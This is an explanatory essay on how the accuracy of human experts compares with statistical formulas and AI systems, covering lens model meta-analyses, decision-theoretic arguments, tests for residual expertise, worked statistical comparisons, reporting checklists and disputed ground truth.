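Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, G was 0.81, Re was 0.79, Rs was 0.80 and C was 0.05. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and formulas imitating them would have reached 0.64. More than three-quarters of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with two or three unrelated cues. Professional judgment is usually less accurate. Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found an average accuracy of 0.42 over 43 tasks, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

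Experts and novices differ in a way that the overall averages don't show. The first four columns of figures below are Karelaia and Hogarth's averages. The last three come from putting those averages into the equation, and are only rough because the average of a product is not the product of the averages.

| Judges | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge's accuracy | Imitation's accuracy | C needed to break even |
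|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Novices seem more accurate because they got easier tasks. The larger gap is in C, which reflects knowledge that the weighted cues miss. Experts have almost enough of this knowledge to offset their inconsistency, while novices mostly lack it. Part of the gap is artificial, because many laboratory papers gave no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as zero.

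*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) gives a more direct estimate, based on 52 tasks. It leaves out studies in which judges got feedback as they went along, because professionals rarely get any. The imitations beat the judges by 0.07 on average, novices by 0.12 and experts by 0.03. The gap for experts is small enough to be chance. The paper counts 42 of the 52 tasks as wins for the imitation, but its own list has 35 gaps above zero, six at zero and 11 below.

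They also report that after correcting for measurement error, the imitations help experts more than novices, by 0.22 against 0.17. This is probably a mistake, and the expert and novice columns appear to have been switched. The uncorrected figures in the same table are reversed too, and they give experts a gap of 0.16 on a group of tasks where every individual expert result is zero or slightly negative.

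So an experienced professional on a realistic task is about as accurate as a formula that imitates them. This is better than Dawes and colleagues suggested in 1993, when they wrote that the part of judgment not explained by weighted cues was consistently unrelated to accuracy. But a formula that weights the cues equally usually beats the imitation, so matching the imitation is still a modest result.

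Karelaia and Hogarth found that the imitation has less of an advantage over the judge when the judges are experienced, when they can learn during the task, when the cues overlap, and when they have to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to work out the cues were less consistent but weighted them better, and reached an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who received the cues ready-made. Many comparisons of experts with formulas give the expert a typed summary, which removes the work of finding and assessing cues, the part of the job that experts seem to do best.

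Experience doesn't explain every case in which people beat formulas built to imitate their judgments. Psychologists estimating patients' IQs from inkblot tests beat their imitations by 0.14 and 0.17, but students doing the same type of task beat theirs by 0.19. A more likely explanation is that a weighted sum was the wrong kind of formula for that task.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht argues that the formula's record needs no psychology to explain it. The rules of the comparison are enough. His argument uses decision theory that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s:

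1. Everyone agrees to judge predictors by their average score over many cases, using a scoring rule fixed in advance.
2. Predictions may use only the recorded data, so two people with identical files must get the same prediction.
3. Sort the cases into groups with identical files. The overall score is then the average of the groups' scores, with bigger groups counting for more.
4. In each group, some share q of the people have the outcome, such as violating parole. Write S(p, 1) for the score of a prediction p when the outcome happens and S(p, 0) for its score when it doesn't. The group's average score is q·S(p, 1) + (1−q)·S(p, 0).
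5. The only fact about the group in that expression is q. The best prediction therefore depends on the outcome rate and the scoring rule, and on nothing else. Under the Brier score, it is q itself.

For example, imagine 100 men with identical files, 30 of whom will violate parole. If the score is the number of correct predictions, the best policy is to predict that none of them will violate parole, which is right 70 times. An expert who treats each man as an individual and tries to pick out the 30 violators, using only the files, can expect to classify nine of them and 49 of the others correctly. That is 58 correct predictions, 12 fewer than the simple policy.

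Recht concludes that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" once both sides agree to score by averages. This is true of the best possible rule, because no expert who uses only the recorded data can beat a rule based on the true outcome rate for every type of file.

But nobody knows those rates. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow for more than two million combinations, so even a very large prison system would have no past cases for most of them. Any real formula must assume that the factors combine in some simple way, such as adding up, and it could lose to an expert if that assumption were bad enough. Researchers learned from comparisons like those of Dawes and Corrigan that crude formulas come close to the best possible rule, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. Recht's argument explains why an expert with the same data can't be much better than a good formula, and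 the lens model studies explain why the expert is usually worse.

Another question is whether averages are the right way to judge predictions. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because whether he reoffends depends on reasons of his own. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to this kind of objection in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide to treatment either. Hill seems right about prediction, since an expert who relies on experience is also generalizing from past cases, only from fewer of them and without a written count. Allport's point is stronger as an objection to how institutions treat people, which is a separate question from who predicts better.

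Recht's argument also suggests where the formula's advantage should end. Like Meehl's claim, it covers only questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. It also assumes that the future resembles the past, and formulas often fail in practice when it doesn't. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues argue that a formula is easy to update, whereas clinicians seldom learn how their predictions turned out. But this helps only if institutions do the updating. Recht adds that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the expert can't predict them any better than the formula can.

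### Broken legs

The second step of the argument requires identical predictions for identical files, but an expert who knows something outside the file can do better by departing from this rule. In the standard example, from Meehl, a table gives a man a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but a clinician who knows he has a broken leg will rightly put it near zero. Likewise, if extra knowledge makes 20 of the expert's 30 predicted violations among the 100 parolees correct, the expert is right about 80 parolees, ten more than the formula.

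Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such facts, but he insisted that someone check. When a clinician says that a patient is different, or that they are surer than usual, Meehl would look at how often the clinician has been right on similar occasions. If that record is worse than the table's, he advised ignoring the clinician. He ended his book with the line "always the actuary will have the final word".

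For yes-or-no predictions, an expert who overrules the formula gains one correct prediction when right and loses one when wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the expert therefore improves on the formula only by being right in more than half of these cases. A broken leg easily passes this test because it is an undisputed fact and its effect on moviegoing is nearly certain. An impression that a prisoner seems sincere has neither advantage, though the expert may feel equally sure about it.

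People tend to see too many "broken legs", or exceptions to a formula. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to identify winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the winner had come from the team higher in the standings 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups averaged fewer right answers than they would have by always following the rule.

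It is a mistake to abandon a formula just because it sometimes misses unusual facts that a person would notice. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though nobody had found a clinician who did better. A formula's worst errors are often easy to see because any person would have avoided them. The errors it prevents are harder to notice because they are spread over many ordinary cases.

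Some broken-leg exceptions can be added to the formula. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding anything clinicians think important, including their general impressions, to find out whether it predicts anything. This won't work for most exceptions, which are too rare to have a record. Each kind may happen only once in a thousand cases, but there are a great many kinds.

### Do judges already behave like formulas?

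*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often the written record omits something a decision-maker used. The study covers 22,361 hearings from 2020 to 2025 before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide whether certain defendants may go free on a promise to return or must post cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers used a program to list every small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that predicts the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one.

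In about 18% of the cases, none of a magistrate's trees could predict the ruling. The team read the hearing records for 100 of these cases and found an explanation outside the data in every one. Sometimes a clerk had ticked the wrong box. In other cases the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or had heard details at the hearing that no field in the database covered, such as how violent an assault had been. Some of these look like real broken-leg cases. But the study has no data on what the defendants did next, so it can't show whether the magistrates were right to act on this information.

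The main finding, that simple rules can describe most judges, is weaker than it sounds. On the full data, the best decision tree matched at least 85% of rulings for only four of the 21 magistrates, and the median was 78%. The number of magistrates rose to 17 after the team removed the cases that no tree could predict and fitted new trees to the rest, which was bound to improve the match.

The results on consistency matter more for the comparison with formulas. In matched pairs of similar cases, a magistrate made the same ruling about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Some of the disagreement must come from details that the matching missed. Even so, the magistrates seem to have followed 21 different policies, each inconsistently, and these can't all have been close to the best one. In lens model terms, the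 departures from the best policy lower G, and the inconsistency lowers Rs.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts in some fields do have good intuition, and in 2009 the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out which fields. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often choose a good plan at once without comparing alternatives, while Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens and the person has had an adequate chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback. They also agreed that an expert's own confidence is a poor guide, because people feel just as sure when these conditions are missing.

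Chess players, fire commanders and nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of those nurses can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. People who forecast the long-term success of a job candidate or a political regime mostly don't meet them, since the outcomes are far off and depend heavily on chance. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician known for sensing which patients would develop typhoid, who was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

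Across lens model studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found that practice improved judges' accuracy, most of all in field studies. Learning the outcome of each case did not help, but being told how the cues relate to the outcome did. A doctor who finds out what happened to each patient may therefore still learn little about which signs mattered.

Experts who meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't always beat the formula. Weather forecasters work in a fairly regular environment and learn within a day whether they were right, but on the four temperature and rainfall tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, they did exactly as well as the formulas imitating them. The conditions are more useful for deciding whether an expert is worth listening to than for deciding whether the expert beats an algorithm trained on the same regularities.

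### Testing for residual expertise

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. Residual expertise is the information about the outcome that the expert's judgment adds to the algorithm's prediction. C in the lens model is an early measure of it, but C covers only knowledge beyond a weighted sum, and a modern algorithm can capture much more than a weighted sum can.

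In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur, Loren Laine and colleagues (2023) proposed a test of whether an expert uses information that isn't in a given set of data. They pair cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so, which no algorithm using only those data can tell apart. If the expert has no other knowledge, it shouldn't matter which of the expert's two predictions goes with which case. So the researchers swap the predictions within each pair at random, recalculate the expert's accuracy, and repeat this many times. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the expert must be using something that isn't in the data.

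For example, suppose there are ten pairs of parolees with matching files. In each pair, one man violated parole and the other didn't, and the expert predicted a violation for only one of the two men. If the expert picked the right man in nine of the ten pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because ten coin tosses produce nine or more heads about 1% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often use a standard risk score for this. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the test showed that the doctors were using information the score did not contain. Comparing accuracy alone would have favored automation and would not have revealed this.

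The result depends on the data available to the model. Doctors who add useful information to a short risk score might add none to a model that uses all their notes. The test also doesn't show what the doctors noticed, and it needs closely matched cases, which become scarce when each case has hundreds of recorded details.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah (2024) dealt with the shortage of matches by replacing pairs with larger groups of cases that a whole family of algorithms can't usefully tell apart. Within each group, they check whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome. They tested the method on chest X-rays, which algorithms often read better than radiologists on average. Radiologists' readings could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of the patients, and the method identifies those patients in advance.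 Studies of people and AI working together would have to test whether radiologists still contribute what they know after seeing an algorithm's answer. But a hospital with this result could write a deferral rule that sends radiologists the cases where their readings are known to improve predictions.

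## What makes a head-to-head comparison fair?

A comparison can be unfair even when the expert and the algorithm take the same test. Burgess tested his formula on the men whose records he had used to build it, and Sarbin's counselors had interviews that his equation never used. Modern AI adds new problems, since a language model's training data may have included the answers, and the humans it beats may be online workers who saw each picture for a fraction of a second.

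*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to allow for human limits such as fatigue and poor memory, to give people and machines the same trials, and to run the human half of a study as carefully as psychologists would. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that a reported gap between people and machines disappeared when both were tested under similar conditions. The checklist below combines advice from both papers with questions from *QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues) for judging comparisons of medical tests.

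| Question to ask | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Do both sides have the same information? | Extra facts look like better judgment |
| Do both sides judge the same cases? | One side gets an easier set |
| Do the cases resemble those in practice? | The result holds only for an artificial mix |
| Do the humans have normal time, tools and pay? | Rushed or careless people make the AI look good |
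| Are the humans the people who would otherwise do the job? | The AI beats the wrong opponent |
| Did both sides take the test under the same protocol? | An old human score reflects unknown conditions |
| Could the AI have seen the answers? | Memory looks like skill |
| Are the graders unaware of whose work they are grading? | Opinions about AI affect the score |

### Information, time and pay

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bone disease without clinical information or earlier images. They had nearly the same information as the AI, so the comparison is a fair test of which reads a single X-ray better. But it is a poor guide to whether AI should replace radiologists, who would normally have the clinical information and earlier images. Petrick, Chen and colleagues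 (2023), who work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), note in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that laboratory studies often withhold this kind of information.

An institution considering replacement should also run a second comparison, in which the expert has everything the job provides and the AI has everything it would receive in use. If the expert wins only this second comparison, giving the AI some of the expert's extra information might close the gap.

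Whether people outscore an AI model can depend on how long they see an image and when they read the question. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people 960 questions about images, taken from ten tests for AI models. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and read the question only afterwards, got 67% right. People who read the question first and had no time limit got 81% right. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

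Expert studies need similar care with preparation and tools. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They all had the same computing and time budgets and could not use AI to design experiments. *DALPHIN* (2026), a comparison of AI with pathologists, allowed textbooks and journal articles but no AI tools. Barring AI makes sense when the study is testing whether an AI system beats experts working without AI. For a hospital where pathologists already use AI, it is more useful to compare the system with a pathologist using the usual software.

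Pay matters because people who earn a fixed sum per task can earn more by rushing. Cowley and colleagues timed pilot participants to set pay at roughly $15 an hour. They also mixed in easy questions to catch people who weren't paying attention.

### Which cases

The simplest requirement is that the AI and the experts judge the same cases, but few studies have done this well. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 82 studies comparing deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Only 14 tested both on the same cases from outside the data used to develop the model. Yang and colleagues also accept randomly assigning each case to either the AI or the experts, though this needs more cases, as the worked example below shows.

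Researchers often add diseased cases to a comparison, because a random sample of mostly healthy people would contain too few. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a study of breast screening, 14% to 30% of the cases in the source data were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. According to Petrick and colleagues, adding diseased cases doesn't in itself change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, but it does change other measures.

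If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20% of the people tested have the disease, 69% of those it flags are ill. If 0.5% have the disease, only about 4% of those it flags are ill. A hospital that planned its staffing from the 69% figure would have far too few people to follow up the false alarms.

Choosing cases for their difficulty is riskier, because a case that is hard for people may not be hard for a machine. Funke and colleagues reexamined a 2016 study that cropped and blurred photographs until one more tiny reduction left most people unable to recognize the object. That last reduction lowered human recognition by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 and machine recognition by only 0.14. The study concluded that machines lacked something people use to see, but it had chosen the images based on where people failed. When Funke and colleagues let a neural network find its own smallest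 recognizable images, a tiny further reduction lowered its recognition by 0.99.

The mix of cases can also determine the winner. Cowley and colleagues showed 134 people and a simple image classifier five categories of invented objects, with five examples of each, and then a new category with only one example. On difficult trials, the classifier did better on the familiar categories (80% against 72%) and much worse on the new one (37% against 70%). At these rates, the classifier wins overall only if fewer than about 19% of the objects belong to the new category.

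### Which experts

A fair comparison measures the AI against whoever would otherwise do the job. For a hospital, this is usually an ordinary specialist working under normal conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which suits its question about general human abilities but would be of little use to a hospital. *DALPHIN* had an expert in the relevant subspecialty and three non-experts review each case, so readers can compare the AI with each group.

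The best expert is a demanding standard for AI, partly because the best result includes some luck. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task, out of at least two. If attempts by equally skilled people vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two will typically be about six points above the average. A panel is also harder to beat than its individual members. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, are right about 90% of the time by majority vote. Real panels gain less, because experts with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

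Reader dropout can also change the comparison. In the breast screening study, 28 readers signed up and 14 finished. The ones who stayed may have been more skilled or more interested than those who left.

### Old human scores

Researchers often compare a new model with a human score from an earlier paper instead of testing people again. To see how far such scores can be trusted, Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about images. Of these papers, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that these gaps in documentation don't show that the original studies were careless.

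They also compared three published human scores with their own results. Under their most favorable conditions, people scored within two points of the published 89.5% on one test and 13 points below the published figure on another. On the third, which involves finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 99% and theirs was 61%. A model that scored 80% on that test would be 19 points below the published human score and 19 points above theirs. The comparison with published scores is approximate, because they used a sample of 96 questions from each test and reduced every question to two options. Their fixed image size may also have made some details impossible to see.

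In medicine, AI is often compared with decisions that experts have already made. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reviewed 31 studies comparing AI advice with the decisions of cancer specialists, and 29 of them were retrospective. In those studies, the AI worked from a finished case file, whereas the specialists had made their decisions as the facts came in.

### Leaked answers and blind grading

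Medical AI developers usually train a model on some patients and test it on others. Petrick and colleagues describe two ways this separation can fail. Images of the same patient may end up in both the training and test sets, so the model is tested partly on patients it was trained on. Or the developer may split one hospital's patients at random, so the training and test images share the same scanner and local practices. Petrick and colleagues recommend testing at different hospitals, or at least on patients from a later period.

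General-purpose models are harder to check because their training data may include any published test, and outsiders usually can't inspect it. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test based on programming contests, compared models' scores on contests held before and after their training data ended. No model's performance changed noticeably around that date, which suggests that leaked answers had little effect. This check requires dated cases from both before and after the cutoff. Kachmar and colleagues found no established way to deal with undisclosed training data, so the safest test probably uses recent, unpublished cases.

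Blinding matters most when people have to grade a report or a treatment plan. Only 8 of the 31 tumor board studies used blinded assessment. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, graders saw a label on every report stating whether a physician had written it or an AI had helped. The paper acknowledges that hiding the labels was feasible and would have made the comparison stronger. Hiding labels may not be enough if graders can recognize the style of AI text, which researchers can check by asking them to guess the author.

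### Why two accuracy figures can mislead

A fair comparison has to account for the kinds of errors each side makes as well as the number. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One test calls everyone healthy, and another catches all 100 but also flags 100 healthy people. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first is useless because it misses every ill patient. Only four of the 31 tumor board studies systematically classified how serious the errors were.

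AUC can also mislead, because a clinic uses only one cut-off. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance modestly raised radiologists' AUC but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. A model with the higher AUC can likewise perform worse than an expert at the cut-off a hospital needs.

The usual way of comparing an AI with experts, averaging the experts' sensitivity and specificity separately, makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose one doctor flags patients readily, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and another flags them reluctantly, with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their average is 77.5% on both measures. Under the standard bell-curve model of diagnosis, the two doctors are equally skilled and differ only in their cut-offs, and a doctor of the same skill with a middle cut-off would reach about 83% on both measures.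 An AI that scored 80% on both would therefore beat the average despite being less skilled than either doctor.

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a review that found this type of average in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people. The paper reanalyzes several well-known studies by fitting a single curve to all the doctors. In one skin cancer study, the average dermatologist had appeared worse than the AI, but the dermatologists' curve had an AUC of 0.97 against the AI's 0.94. The figures are rough because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' results off published graphs by eye. However, it is well established in the statistics of medical tests that this type of average understates the doctors' performance.

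### A worked comparison on 500 cases

Suppose an AI and an expert each judge the same 500 patients as ill or healthy. The AI alone is right on 60 patients and the expert alone is right on 40. On the other 400 they are both right or both wrong, so those patients say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, the 100 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

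(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

A value this large would come up by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), which just meets the usual 5% standard. An exact calculation, which treats the disagreements as 100 coin tosses, gives 5.7% and just misses it. So the result is borderline, and reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would hide that.

The AI leads by 20 cases in 500, or 4 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(100 − 20²/500)/500, or about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 8 points. Pairing makes this interval narrower. If the AI had been right on 84% of 500 patients and the expert on 80% of a different 500, the gap would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to 9.

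If the AI is cheaper or faster, an institution may only need to show that it isn't much worse, which a non-inferiority test checks. The institution first sets a margin, such as 2 points. With that margin, the AI passes if the whole interval lies above −2, as it does here.

Finding no significant difference between an AI and an expert is weaker evidence than showing that the AI is non-inferior, meaning that it trails the expert by less than a set margin. Suppose that, among 500 patients, only the AI is right on 45 and only the expert is right on 55. The AI trails by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −6 to 2. The difference is not significant, but the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 or 5 points and just pass with a margin of 6, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data. According to *Artificial intelligence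 in neurovascular surgery*, a review of AI for conditions such as stroke, comparisons with clinicians often use non-inferiority designs or are too small to detect meaningful differences.

The comparison so far counts every mistake equally. Suppose instead that missing an ill patient is five times as bad as a false alarm, and the 100 disagreements break down as follows.

| Mistakes on the 100 disagreements | Expert | AI |
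|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50 | 15 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 25 |
| All mistakes | 60 | 40 |
| Cost, counting a missed patient as 5 | 100 | 140 |

The AI makes fewer mistakes than the expert but is estimated to do more harm, because it misses more ill patients and each miss counts as five false alarms. A miss therefore counts for four more than a false alarm, so the AI's lead of 20 cases disappears once it misses five more ill patients than the expert does. Its estimated extra harm is equal to 8 false alarms per 100 patients, with an interval from 4 fewer to 20 more. If the institution tolerates extra harm equal to at most 2 false alarms per 100 patients, the AI now fails, although none of its answers have changed. The expert isn't clearly better either, because the interval includes zero.

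The AI may still be usable with a different cut-off. If a missed illness is five times as harmful as a false alarm, then for a patient whose risk of illness is p, flagging has an expected harm of 1 − p and not flagging has an expected harm of 5p. Flagging is therefore the less harmful choice whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%. If the AI flags only patients above 50%, the institution should lower the cut-off and then test the AI again on new patients.

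### Many readers and many cases

The interval in the worked example applies to one AI and one expert, and another expert might have done much better or worse. If experts' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with one expert can estimate the average expert's accuracy only to within about 10 points either way, even with a million cases. With 16 experts, the uncertainty from differences between experts falls to about 2.5 points either way. Cowley and colleagues describe a claim that an image classifier had outperformed humans, which was based on a comparison with one person.

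In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several experts judge many cases, and the analysis counts both the experts and the cases as sources of chance variation. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer show how much this can matter in their reanalysis of CheXNet, an AI that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The original paper reported that CheXNet was significantly better than the average of four radiologists. Once the reanalysis allowed for differences between radiologists, the radiologists' AUC was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 that easily includes CheXNet's 0.77.

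In a fully crossed design, every expert reads every case, which gives the most information per case but takes a lot of expert time. In a split-plot design, the experts divide the cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) calculates how many cases this design would need to show that a program for judging the quality of medical scans agrees with human readers to within a set margin. Four readers would have to judge at least 640 cases between them, or 160 each, for every type of test.

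Petrick and colleagues explain that many such studies compare experts with and without the AI's help, the usual comparison when a company sells software as an aid. Good results in these studies don't show that the AI could work alone. Petrick and colleagues also advise training readers on the software first and randomizing the order of cases and sessions.

### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have two kinds of checklist for these studies. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should state, and risk-of-bias tools help reviewers judge whether the design could have distorted the result. Kachmar and colleagues stress the difference because a paper can fully report a badly designed study.

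| Checklist | Latest version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Reporting how accurately an AI diagnoses |
| CLAIM | 2024 | Reporting studies of AI for medical images |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Reporting randomized trials of AI |
| QUADAS-3 | 2026 | Judging bias in estimates of diagnostic accuracy |
| QUADAS-C | 2021 | Judging bias in comparisons of two or more tests |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Judging bias in prediction models |

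*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in the general 2015 checklist for diagnostic studies. The full list covers whether researchers fixed the cut-off in advance, what information the readers had, and how any outside test data differed from the training data.

Reviewers using QUADAS-3 now judge each accuracy figure separately, so a study that tested two versions of a model can be sound for one and biased for the other. QUADAS-C, which reviewers use together with QUADAS-3, is the most relevant tool for comparing AI with experts. Its questions include whether both tests covered the same patients, whether the way the study was run favored one of them, and whether either test helped determine the correct answers. A dedicated tool, QUADAS-AI, has been in development since 2021,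 but Kachmar and colleagues found no final version as of September 30, 2026.

A paper that claims to follow a guideline may not have done so. According to Kachmar and colleagues, an analysis of studies citing the CLAIM guideline found that many declared adherence without supplying a completed checklist. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that no existing medical AI guideline directly covers tests of what an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for some of what is missing. It asks developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human comparison.

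### Other patients and the next version

A fair test can show who did better on the cases tested, but the ranking may change with different ones. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 70 lost at least some accuracy on outside data. Funke and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the task was to judge whether drawn lines formed a closed shape. A neural network got 99.95% right, and people got 88% in a slightly different version of the task. When the line color changed from black to white, people got 91%, and the network fell to almost chance. It had learned some feature of the original drawings, which the original test could not reveal.

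For this reason, Petrick and colleagues recommend testing at varied sites and reporting results separately for groups such as age, sex and type of scanner. Each group needs enough cases of its own. If 50 of the 500 patients in the worked example belonged to one group, and the rate of disagreement were the same, the interval for that group would extend about 12 percentage points either way.

A result also applies only to the version of the AI that was tested. Companies update their online models, sometimes in ways outsiders can't see, and the only solution Kachmar and colleagues offer is to record the exact version and the date. A hospital could keep a private set of cases and rerun the comparison after each update. But Petrick and colleagues warn that developers who reuse the same test set can end up tuning the model to it, which makes later results too optimistic.

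In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI plan their updates in advance and have regulators assess the plan. Petrick and colleagues also describe research with the University of California, San Francisco, on methods for repeatedly adjusting a model while guaranteeing that the new version is non-inferior to the original. The methods worked in simulations and in a study that predicted the risk of chronic lung disease. They apply to a developer making controlled adjustments to a known model, so they would not help a hospital whose supplier replaced one language model with another.

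## What if the correct answer is unknown or disputed?

Comparing an expert with an algorithm requires ground truth, the answers both are scored against. People who interpret satellite and aerial images have used the term since the 1960s. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a position paper, quotes one definition of it as information from direct measurement at ground level, as opposed to interpretation from a distance. For a medical AI tool, the ground truth is often a radiologist's interpretation of an image, which that definition excludes. In other fields the outcome is on record, but the record may measure the wrong thing or be missing for the cases in which the expert stepped in.

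### When experts write the answer key

If the answer key is an expert's opinion, an algorithm loses a point each time it is right and the expert is wrong. Suppose a radiologist writes the key for 1,000 scans, each of which either shows a disease or doesn't, and gets 900 of them right. The table shows how three hypothetical contestants would score against that key.

| Contestant | Scans really right | Mistakes shared with the key | Score against the key |
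|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, whose mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's | 950 | 5 | 860 |
| A colleague who trained with the radiologist | 900 | 50 | 900 |
| Algorithm B, trained on the radiologist's own readings | 900 | 80 | 960 |

Algorithm A is the best of the three but scores lowest, because the answer key counts the radiologist's mistakes as correct. Algorithm B scores highest because it has learned those mistakes. An answer key written by experts can therefore favor either the human or the machine, depending on whose errors are more like the key's.

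*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines how such keys work in practice. The researchers spent 11 months with 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital, most of them practicing radiologists. The managers were considering five AI tools with impressive published scores. One, for reading mammograms, had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 above the radiologists'. All five disappointed when the hospital tried them on its own cases.

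The managers then looked at where the answers came from. One tool estimates the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. Its makers had used the average reading of three pediatric radiologists as the answer key, while the hospital used the average of two of its own. Radiologists consult different atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. No further test can settle who is right, so a tool could closely match one answer key but not the other. Some answers depended on a decision about what to count as abnormal. For a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, the managers relabeled enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases the tool would move up the queue.

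The two breast cancer tools originally had better answer keys. Their makers had used biopsy results for the mammogram tool, and biopsies or a diagnosis one year later for the ultrasound tool. But the hospital scored both tools mostly against one radiologist's reading. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong, so they remained unsure about both tools. They kept exploring the other three, partly because their existing ways of measuring tumors and bone age were so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on them.

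Lebovitz and colleagues did not find a tool that was better than the radiologists who marked it, and nobody could have found one with keys like these. A clear case of AI being more accurate than its answer key comes from theoretical physics, where specialists can redo a disputed calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, but when they consulted the specialists, they learned that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. Once the specialists had corrected them, Astra's answers to all of these problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

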